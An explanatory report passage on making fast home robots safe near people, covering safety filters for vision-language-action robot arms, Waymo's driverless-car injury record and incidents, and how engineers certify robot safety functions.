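When the person stands still, the speed cap falls as the robot approaches, so the robot slows down smoothly and never quite reaches the minimum distance. A higher α lets the robot stay fast for longer but requires harder braking, up to α² × h. When h is half a metre, the maximum braking is 2 metres per second squared for α = 2 and 8 for α = 4, which is about twice what the tall wheeled robot in the earlier example could manage without tipping over.

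The rule protects people only if the motors can carry it out. Suppose the robot is approaching at 0.5 metres per second when the person speeds up to 1.6. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.22 seconds to reverse direction and reach 0.6 metres per second. By then the person has come 35 cm closer, and the rule requires a retreat at 1.3 metres per second. A robot with its back to a kitchen counter can't retreat.

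Real robots move in several directions at once, so the filter computes the command closest to the original that satisfies the rule for every obstacle. If the controller outputs 0.8 metres per second towards a person and 0.3 sideways, and the cap on approach speed is 0.5, the filter passes on 0.5 and 0.3. An arm can therefore move past someone instead of stopping.

### Measuring how people speed up and slow down

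Parma and colleagues built their filter for a UR10e, an industrial arm that they hung from the ceiling. The filter uses a person's measured acceleration. Their h is the smallest gap that would occur if the arm braked now, minus 0.25 metres. They assume that the arm reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

With these settings, an arm approaching at 0.5 metres per second needs a gap of 0.94 metres if the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for everyone. The required gap falls to 0.66 metres if the arm measures that the person is walking at 1 metre per second and slowing by 1 metre per second squared. An error of 1 metre per second squared in the measured acceleration changes the required gap by only 6 cm, because the arm stops within 0.35 seconds.

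The researchers simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work next to recorded human movements:

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, which assumes 1.6 m/s and keeps the arm on its path | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that lets the arm leave its path freely | 994 | 62.9% |
| Filter that limits how far the arm can leave its path | 789 | 92.9% |

The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as the standard controller. Measured acceleration can't account for all of the difference, because the standard controller also couldn't steer around people.

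In a live test, the arm sometimes kept moving towards a person after h had become negative, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance. That would help, but homes often don't have the space for it.

### Adding a filter to a VLA

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a control barrier function between a VLA and a robot arm. The system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds the object in the camera image, and depth cameras supply its shape. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's hand each in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as h. Each check takes about a third of a millisecond.

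SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark created to test AEGIS, has 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has two versions, one with an extra object close to the target and one with the object in the arm's path. Fifty attempts at each version make 1,600 in total. Without AEGIS, the VLA π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 17.1% of attempts and finished the task in 57.8%. With AEGIS, it avoided the obstacle in 68.9% and finished the task in 67.5%. AEGIS improved the success rate because, without it, the VLAs often knocked over objects that then got in the way.

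In theory, AEGIS guarantees that the robot's hand never touches the obstacle, as long as the ellipsoids enclose both. In the tests they sometimes didn't, because the software picked the wrong object, misplaced it or cut off part of it. To remove measurement errors, AEGIS discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre. This might remove the points for a corner of a milk carton, but it could also remove those for both hands of a person with outstretched arms. AEGIS also guards only the robot's hand, so the robot's forearm can still hit things.

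*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) guards the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the space around the arm into small cells and marks each one as occupied or free, so it doesn't need to identify obstacles. It then solves Poisson's equation to give every point in the free space a value. The value is zero at the surface of any obstacle and positive away from it, so it can serve as the control barrier function. The filter checks this value at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

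Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO again, with their own way of counting collisions and with the correct obstacle already labelled:

| | Avoided collisions | Finished the task | Finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA, held object not guarded | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| With VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

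VLPSA reduced collisions from about three in four attempts to one in eleven. But the robot finished the task without a collision about as often with AEGIS as with VLPSA. In 39% of attempts with VLPSA, the robot avoided collisions but didn't finish.

The obstacles in these tests are simulated household objects that sit still on tables, not people, and the simulated sensors measure distances without noise. Even so, VLPSA couldn't prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to obstacles that never appeared on camera, held objects that slipped in the gripper and quirks of the simulator. The 8.8% figure includes even light touches, so it doesn't measure how often people would be injured.

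### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of the task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the task. A filter given the obstacle's exact starting position, but no updates as it moved, lowered the average collision rate across the four groups of tasks only from 76% to 71%. The paper's own filter, KNOWS, updates the positions of objects 20 times a second and lowered the rate to 27%. The share of tasks finished without a collision rose from 21% to 56%.

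KNOWS also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. A VLA contains many attention heads, parts of the network that determine how much each area of the picture influences the result. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. KNOWS lets the arm touch that object and treats all others as obstacles. If no object stands out clearly, it treats everything as an obstacle. Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond, so KNOWS can do it at every step.

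The main weakness of KNOWS around people is that it fits ellipsoids only to objects present at the start, so a person's hand that reached in later wouldn't have one. KNOWS also guards only the robot's hand, and its calculations take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step.

Another recent filter provides the best evidence on how much of the remaining danger comes from poor perception. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, guard the gripper, wrist and forearm and follow one hazard with a camera. In one set of tests, the hazard slid 30 cm at 5 cm per second. Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced the camera's estimates step by step with exact information from the simulator:

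| What the filter knew | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Where the hazard was at the start | 30.3% |
| Where the camera tracked it | 22.4% |
| Shape from the camera, exact movement | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18.4% |

Perfect knowledge of the hazard would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the remaining collisions. The others probably have several causes. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it only estimates how the forearm moves when the hand does. If no command satisfies the rule, the filter lets the VLA's original command through, so the robot can be unprotected when it is closest to a collision. KNOWS makes an emergency stop in that case, and the UR10e brakes as hard as it can.

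Perception would matter more with real people, who walk about 32 times as fast as the hazard moved in these tests. The tracker updated the hazard's position every quarter of a second, and a person walks 40 cm in that time. When someone carried the hazard by hand across the path of a real arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

### A person reaching into the workspace

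Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA on a real arm putting a banana into a bowl. They trained π0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of this task. In a cluttered scene, the arm hit several objects without the filter and none with it. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm kept its distance, carried on when the space was clear and completed the task twice. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they don't establish a collision rate.

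The filter can react sooner than the VLA because the parts it relies on all run more often. The researchers queried the VLA 10 times a second, while the lidars scanned 20 times a second, the safety function updated 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second. If the delays from the lidar, the safety function and the filter add up, the arm reacts within about 0.08 seconds, compared with up to 0.64 seconds for π0.5 on a cheap graphics card. That would more than halve the gap that the fast robot in the earlier example needs.

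The setup relied on two lidars and two stereo cameras, which together mapped a fixed cube 1.5 metres on each side. A home robot would lack several of these advantages:

- **Outside views:** It has to carry its sensors with it, so its own arm and the furniture hide more of the scene.
- **A fixed base:** When the robot drives, its map has to move with it, and errors in its own position become errors in everyone else's.
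- **A small workspace:** A kitchen 3 metres square and 2.5 metres high has nearly seven times the volume of the cube. VLPSA saves time by mapping only the area around the task in 1 cm cells and the rest in 3 cm cells. With 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 metres on each side, one update took 0.26 seconds.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the first of these problems and describes simulated tests in which a mobile robot has to get past a moving person using only its own sensors.

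Fast people would be a problem even with VLPSA's full set of sensors. The map shows where someone was a moment ago, so the error grows with their speed. With a delay of 0.08 seconds, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second is 13 cm from where the map shows them, and a child running at 3 metres per second is 24 cm from where it shows them. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that the arm's motors can be too slow to move it away from a fast obstacle. A person walking in from the edge of the cube reaches the middle in less than half a second.

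### Robots that avoid contact and get nothing done

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, tested a filter in the closest simulation to a shared kitchen, the tasks from Cui and colleagues in which an arm has to work around a human hand. They ran each version of π0.5 450 times, both before and after it had trained on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations:

| | Broke a safety rule | Finished without breaking one |
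|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 74% | 4% |
| Original π0.5 with filter | 28% | 8% |
| Safety-trained π0.5 | 54% | 23% |
| Safety-trained π0.5 with filter | 4% | 23% |

Cui and colleagues found that π0.5 collided with unfamiliar hands and objects in 10% of attempts, while Wang and colleagues recorded violations in 81% of attempts at that level. The two groups probably ran the tests or counted violations differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

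The filter made the safety-trained VLA much safer but no more useful. In nearly three-quarters of attempts, the robot broke no safety rule but didn't finish the task. A filter of this kind can block unsafe movements, but it can't find another way to do the task. When it blocks an action, the robot backs its arm off a little, observes the scene again and waits for the VLA to output another action. If the VLA keeps outputting the same movement, the robot makes no progress on the task.

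A safety filter can prevent collisions but also keep a learned controller from finishing its task, a problem that better training can largely solve. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always in the way. Without a filter, the learned controller, π0.5, hit the obstacle every time. With one, it never did, but it finished only 1 in 20 attempts at each task. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training demonstrations didn't cover, and π0.5 usually couldn't finish the task from there.

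The researchers then trained π0.5 on the same number of more varied demonstrations. In one set, the arm took curved or sideways routes with nothing in its path, and in the other it went over or around obstacles. With the filter on, π0.5 now finished 65% to 90% of attempts, still without a collision. Training without obstacles was enough to reach 65% and 75% on the two tasks, so a VLA can learn to cope with a filter's corrections without practising around obstacles.

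π0.5 still needed the filter despite its varied training. Without the filter, it hit familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of attempts at the sponge task and unfamiliar ones in 50% to 65%. But all the obstacles stood still. A moving person would repeatedly force the arm to change course, so the success rates would probably be lower in a busy kitchen.

### Which contact should the robot allow?

A filter that prevented all contact would make housework impossible, because a robot has to touch the towel it folds, so each of these systems needs exceptions. CarryOn uses a vision-language model to identify the target and destination from the instruction, finds them in the camera image and removes them from the list of obstacles. It keeps separate lists for the gripper and the object it is carrying, and sensibly treats anything it can't identify as an obstacle. Perception takes eight times as long as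 the filtering. Each update takes 0.17 seconds, and a person walks 27 cm in that time.

Exceptions also leave gaps in the protection. VLPSA clears the boxes around the target and the destination from its map, so a child's fingers in the bowl could be removed too. It also ignores measurements within a few centimetres of the arm, because they usually come from the arm itself, so the filter could miss a hand resting on the robot's forearm.

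Contact limiting can cover these gaps. Parma and colleagues cite an earlier filter that allows contact but caps the arm's speed to limit the force of an impact. A light arm with such a cap could touch the child's fingers in the bowl without injuring them, as long as it wasn't holding anything sharp or hot and couldn't trap them against the side.

### What the filter leaves for intelligence to do

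These results weaken one argument for the claim that robots mainly lack intelligence. How often a VLA hits things is a poor guide to how safe the whole robot would be, because a filter with a few lines of mathematics can prevent most of those collisions. The VLA itself can therefore be less safe, but its behavior still matters, because an imperfect filter fails more often when the controller keeps sending it unsafe commands. With the same filter, the original π0.5 broke a safety rule around hands nearly seven times as often as the safety-trained version.

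The filter makes safety depend much less on the VLA and more on perception. Perception is easiest when the robot only has to avoid occupied space, as in a hallway. When the robot makes a bed, another component has to detect a child under the blanket, because a control barrier function provides no way to distinguish the child from the blanket.

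## What do self-driving cars show about fast machines near people?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. These taxis are the best existing test of whether perception, prediction and planning can keep people safe from a fast machine, because padding can't make a two-tonne car harmless. In the simple collision model for robots, a car that hits an adult at 25 mph (11 metres per second) transfers about 200 times as much energy to their body as 1X's 30 kg humanoid NEO would by walking into them.

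A Waymo is an ordinary car with added sensors and computers, so its brakes and bodywork are much like those of other cars. If Waymos injure fewer people than human-driven cars, most of the difference probably comes from replacing the human driver.

### The safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data hub. The hub compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

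| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals follow from the crash counts. They allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human figures.

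Seven pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 39 million miles, or one in about 2.6 million hours of driving if the cars average 15 mph. At that hourly rate, a home robot working four hours a day would injure someone about once in 1,800 years. But the robot would work indoors with a family, whereas a car is well away from anyone on foot most of the time.

The reduction in injuries has been stable as the distance driven has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the distance has since grown almost fortyfold.

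Waymo's own researchers produced those figures, but an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, broadly agrees with them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

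### How fair is the comparison?

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The age of the cars explains little of the gap, since Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models.

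Other differences are harder to remove. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) lists limitations of the IIHS study, including that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so some of the reduction in severe injuries may come from driving on slow streets. Waymo's hub leaves out freeways for both groups but doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

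Results for a single city can depend heavily on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two count different kinds of crash, and Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most, which are often busy and dangerous.

Even if human drivers injured only half as many pedestrians as the hub estimates, Waymo's rate would still be about 85% lower. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. IIHS also couldn't calculate rates for other driverless fleets, since their operators don't publish their mileage. The good record therefore covers only one company on the streets it has chosen. Quartz (2026) notes that these are all city roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. An American association of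 insurers still wants better data on claims and repair costs before its members price driverless miles differently, as Washington reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026).

Even with these reservations, the cars are good evidence that a heavy, hard machine can move fast near people and rarely injure them. Replacing the human driver greatly reduced injuries on city streets, though the body of the car stayed much the same, so the driver seems to have been the main limit on safety there.

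### Crashes and investigations

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo said its system detected the child and slowed down, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, according to Hawkins (2026), and hit the child at under 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

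Braking from 17 to 6 mph cut the energy of the impact to about an eighth. A slightly lower starting speed could have prevented it altogether. Over the same braking distance, the car could have stopped completely from:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

Driving about 1 mph slower might therefore have been enough. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school, which includes how fast it should have been going before the child came into view. A home robot approaching an open doorway also has to choose its speed before it can see whether someone is about to come through.

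Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, breaking a rule that protects children. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after one of the cars did this in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these failures don't appear in the injury figures.

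In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). The software failed to handle a temporary change to a familiar road, and homes change in this way every day.

Two severe Waymo crashes that summer began when another car hit someone. In Los Angeles, a driver hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart, then swerved into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports, citing police, that a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo. Better software in the Waymos might not have prevented either crash.

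### What made it possible

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars rely on much more than a good neural network. They combine cameras, lidar and radar because each works where another fails. Radar, for example, still works in heavy rain and fog. Detailed maps show the permanent layout of the streets, so the computer can focus on what has changed.

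A separate layer of software checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks dangerous ones. It does much the same job as a safety filter on a robot arm, although it also uses AI. Another program, the Critic, searches for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. When one car makes a mistake, engineers can then correct it in every car, though corrections don't always work, as the school buses show.

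Waymo also expanded slowly. The project began in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. A person at a remote centre can provide information when a car's software can't interpret a situation.

The record doesn't show what intelligence can do by itself, because the cars also depend on lidar and radar hardware, and lanes, kerbs and traffic lights make other people's movements easier to predict. Nobody can yet say how well cheaper sensors would do. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and had driven only 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网. That is far too short a distance for a comparison, since human drivers would injure a pedestrian only about once every 2.9 million miles on the streets where Waymo operates.

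### Streets and homes compared

| | City street | Home | Easier place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a collision | Often severe | Often minor, if the robot is light and slow | Home |
| Option to stop | Other cars may run into it | Usually safe for a robot on wheels | Home |
| Room to stop | Tens of metres | One to three metres | Street |
| Hidden people | Mostly behind vehicles | Behind doors, furniture and the robot's own arm | Street |
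| Rules of movement | Lanes, signals, crossings | Almost none | Street |
| Intended contact | None | Most of the work | Street |
| Sensors and computing | Large budget, large battery | Small budget, small battery | Street |
| Data | Public streets, shared by a fleet | Private rooms, each one different | Street |

The home's greatest advantage over the road is that a robot can usually stop safely. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. So many of the remaining injuries probably come from other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind. A robot that stops in a hallway has no traffic behind it, although a person could trip over it and a walking robot could fall.

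The robot's other advantage over a car is low speed. If it fails to stop in time, it may only bump someone gently, so its perception could be less reliable than a car's for the same rate of injury. This advantage disappears if the robot is carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil.

A self-driving car moves faster than a home robot but has more room to stop. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, and on an open street its sensors can detect a pedestrian at several times that distance. The fast robot in the earlier example needs 1.6 metres to stop in a kitchen only 3 metres across, so it has little time to correct an initial perception error. The car loses its advantage when something hides a person until the last moment, as in Santa Monica, and in a home this happens at nearly every doorway.

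Traffic rules let cars move fast within a metre or two of people, because pedestrians usually stay on the pavement and drivers usually wait at red lights. Families could create a few similar rules at home, such as a strip of floor where the robot always drives, but small children and pets would ignore them.

A car's task is also simpler because it should never touch anything except the road. It can brake for any solid object its sensors detect ahead, without working out whether the object is a person or a bin. A home robot has to touch things to do its job, so the cars' record is much better evidence about a robot crossing a room than about one making a bed or helping someone get up.

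A self-driving taxi also has more money and power available for sensing and computing than a home robot does. The taxi carries paying passengers for much of the day, which helps pay for expensive sensors. A home robot that sells for around $20,000 has to fit its sensors, computer, motors and hands into that price. Its battery is also much smaller, so sensing and computing that would hardly drain a car's battery can take a large share of the robot's power.

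A home robot would also be compared with safer humans than a self-driving car is. Human drivers injure so many people that Waymo could have 183 injury crashes and still cut injuries by four-fifths. A human cleaner hardly ever injures a child by bumping into them, so a robot would have to be extremely safe to match one. Proving that it was could take a very large number of accident-free hours.

### Corso's playbook

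Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and co-founder of the AI company Voxel51, argues in *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) that makers of home robots should solve one problem at a time, as carmakers did when they went from basic cruise control to systems that keep their distance and follow a lane. He also thinks home robots will meet far more unexpected situations than cars do, because every home has its own layout and every family its own habits.

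Corso says that a home robot has to work safely 99.999% of the time. If that means operating time, a robot that works four hours a day could be unsafe for about 53 seconds a year. If it means one failure in 100,000 meetings with a person, a robot that meets people forty times a day would fail about once in seven years, and a million such robots would fail about 400 times a day in total. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does, which could range from a gentle bump to a burn.

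His advice to go step by step is sound, but the best safety record came from different steps than the ones he describes. Cruise control and lane following still need an attentive driver, and IIHS warns that people lose concentration when they only have to supervise. Waymo instead removed the driver and limited where the car could go. A home equivalent would be a robot that works unsupervised in one room or on one job, such as a laundry robot that stays in one place. It would take on more as its safety record grew. Asking parents to watch a fast robot and step in before it hits a child would have the same weakness as driver assistance.

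Corso's point about data is the hardest to answer. Waymo can study every mile its cars drive because they drive in public. A robot that learns from a home may have to send its maker recordings of when a family eats and how its members argue. Robots could do much of their learning in simulation or in the homes of paid volunteers, but both would miss some of the unusual situations that matter most for safety. A map of a home is also useful to fewer robots, since Waymo's whole fleet can use a map of San Francisco, while a map of one flat helps only the robot in it. But that robot sees the same few rooms every day, so its map should be very good.

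He is more doubtful about remote helpers, and writes that another human is not the answer in the home. Weave already uses remote specialists for its laundry robots, so some customers evidently accept them. They can help when a robot has stopped and doesn't know how to continue. They can't replace the robot's own reactions, because a child who runs out from behind a sofa may reach the robot before a remote worker can notice and press a button.

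## How could anyone show that a fast home robot is safe?

A robot could be safe enough for a home even if no one could show it. Ding and colleagues, Siemens engineers who timed how long a walking Unitree G1 takes to stop, see a similar problem in factories. They write that the barrier to using humanoids near people is "not capability but functional safety". Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether a machine's protective parts will work when someone needs them. If the same is true in homes, the limit on a robot's speed is a lack of evidence that would satisfy a regulator, an insurer or a parent.

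### How many hours of evidence?

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a sock, so safety engineers count dangerous events per hour of operation rather than all mistakes.

Suppose a company wants to show that its robot seriously injures someone at most once in a million hours. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of completing a test without one is:

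chance of no injuries = e^(−injury rate × hours tested)

A robot that injures someone once per million hours on average has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without an injury. Three million injury-free hours therefore give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

highest plausible injury rate = 3 ÷ injury-free hours

A thousand robots working 8 hours a day would need 375 days to complete the test. One injury during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 590 days.

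A robot has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot three times as safe as the target has only a 37% chance of getting through three million hours without an injury, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The target is also fairly lenient. If a million homes each had a robot that worked four hours a day and just met the target, the robots would seriously injure about four people a day. Showing that a robot is ten times safer than the target would take the same thousand robots more than ten years.

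Agility's Digit had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if nobody was hurt, the rule of three would exclude only injury rates above one per 22,000 hours. Digit also worked behind barriers, so its hours are very weak evidence about what would happen with a child in the room.

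Test hours count only for the speed and software that the company tested. A fleet that always slows to 0.25 metres per second near people produces no evidence about passing them at 1.5. Retraining a VLA can change how it behaves in any situation, so strictly the count should restart after every update, and a company that updates its robots every few months would never finish testing.

Counting milder events is much quicker. Suppose crash tests show that at most one in a thousand unintended contacts causes a serious injury. The company then has to show only that its robot touches someone unintentionally less than once per thousand hours, which takes 3,000 hours. A light, padded body makes serious injuries from contact rarer, so the robot is both safer and easier to prove safe. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure would also have to hold for toddlers and frail people, and for contact with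 whatever the robot is carrying.

### How engineers certify a safety function

Engineers calculate how often each of a factory machine's safety functions could fail dangerously, so the factory doesn't have to wait three million hours before switching the machine on. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, but injures someone only if that person is in the way. Each performance level in ISO 13849-1 has a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The last column shows how long a test without failures would have to run to demonstrate that rate directly.

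| Performance level | Dangerous failures allowed per million hours | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fewer than 100 | 30,000 |
| b | Fewer than 10 | 300,000 |
| c | Fewer than 3 | 1 million |
| d | Fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| e | Fewer than 0.1 | 30 million |

Ding and colleagues show how the calculation works with an emergency stop for ordinary machinery. A button detects the demand to stop, a safety computer processes it, and two contactors (heavy electrical switches) cut the power. The engineers add up the three failure rates, in dangerous failures per billion hours:

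0.9 (button) + 5.0 (computer) + 1.45 (contactors) ≈ 7.35

That is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, well within level e. Nobody tested the system for that long. The figures for the contactors are based on how many times such a switch can operate before it wears out, and on there being two of them. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the computer detects the fault.

Suppose a single contactor fails to open once in 10,000 uses. Two that failed independently would both fail only once in 100 million uses. But heat or a bad batch can disable both at once, so engineers also allow for common causes. If one failure in ten affects both contactors, the pair fails about once in 100,000 uses, a tenth as often as a single contactor.

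A neural network doesn't fit this method well because its mistakes don't come from wear. A second copy given the same picture will make the same mistake, so the backup adds nothing. A radar or a differently trained network would help more, but it may still make some of the same mistakes. The failure rate also depends on the home. A detector that misses babies on rugs won't fail that way in a flat without a baby, and a manufacturer can't look up how often its customers' babies lie on rugs.

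Standards committees are working on this. Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that it is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions. The specification would require makers to measure how often a network fails and under what conditions, detect failures as they happen, and keep checking robots after the sale. Continued checks matter because a network's performance can decline as homes come to differ from its training data. These requirements are sensible, but someone still has to collect the data needed to meet them.

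### A simple monitor around a complicated controller

The usual solution is to leave the complicated controller uncertified and add a simple certified monitor, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot when something enters a preset zone.

The third generation of Agility Robotics' robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but a communication problem between the two could make Digit fall. The company later built in a safety PLC, a small industrial computer that can step in when the main computer has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It can bring Digit to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the robots behind barriers.

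A simple monitor slows a robot down because it has to allow for the worst case. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes an autonomous forklift that works at full speed only while cameras show nobody in the area. In the earlier example of a robot one metre from a person, knowing that the person won't approach raises the safe speed from 1.19 to 2.37 metres per second. A good but uncertified prediction can't justify the higher speed, so the robot has to keep to the lower one.

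The Siemens robot had a safeguard of this kind, an onboard lidar that could stop it when something was in its way. The lidar probably made the robot safer, but Ding and colleagues left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliably it worked or whether it would keep working if the robot's other systems failed. Uncertified perception and planning can therefore prevent injuries without raising the speed that a certifier would allow.

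Certified stops can also be inconvenient. After any stop, the Siemens robot stays still until an operator checks the area and acknowledges the stop on a screen. If a home robot followed the same rule and stopped for people forty times a day, somebody would have to restart it each time. To avoid this, it would need to restart safely by itself, which means reliably detecting that the person has gone.

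### When cutting the power is dangerous

A monitor can make an ordinary machine safe by switching it off. When a factory arm loses power, it brakes and stays where it is. But a walking robot falls, so it is safe only while its computer, sensors and motors keep it balanced. Ding and colleagues call the resulting hole in certification the fail-passive gap.

Their feasibility study, from August 2026, identifies the part of the G1's stopping system that has no known failure rate. The light curtain, safety computer and radio link that signal the G1 to stop are all of a type that can reach performance level e, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for each. The last step in an ordinary machine would be the two contactors, but in the G1 it is balance software from Unitree, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody knows how often that software fails, so engineers can't calculate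 a failure rate or assign a performance level for the robot as a whole.

The G1 didn't fall in any of the twelve trials in which the engineers cut its connection, but that is compatible with a true fall rate as high as 22%. If a home robot makes one safety stop an hour, it has to fall in fewer than one stop in a million to keep falls below one per million hours. Showing this takes three million stops without a fall. At one stop a minute, day and night, that would take one robot almost six years, or a hundred robots three weeks.

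Three weeks is feasible, and far quicker than waiting for injuries, because testers can trigger stops at will. They would have to include wet floors, rugs, stairs and full laundry baskets, and repeat the test after any change to the balance software. If a robot could keep its balance through three million varied stops, its maker could demonstrate this fairly cheaply, so the fail-passive gap is partly a gap in ability. The robot would still need a computer that rarely fails. NVIDIA (2026) describes the chip in its IGX Thor computer as suitable for safety functions up to about level d, with one section suitable up to about level e. Those ratings cover faults in the chip, not mistakes by the software that runs on it.

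Wheeled robots with a stable base avoid this problem, and Ding and colleagues note that industrial fixed arms and wheeled platforms already have mature standards. A company that wants to certify a home robot soon therefore has good reason to put it on wheels.

### A robot that sits down

Agility's approach is to bring the robot closer to the floor. On 15 September 2026 it introduced Digit 5, a robot intended to work near people without barriers. According to the company's press release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), the robot monitors its surroundings and responds to people by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes Agility's video, in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as someone comes around a corner.

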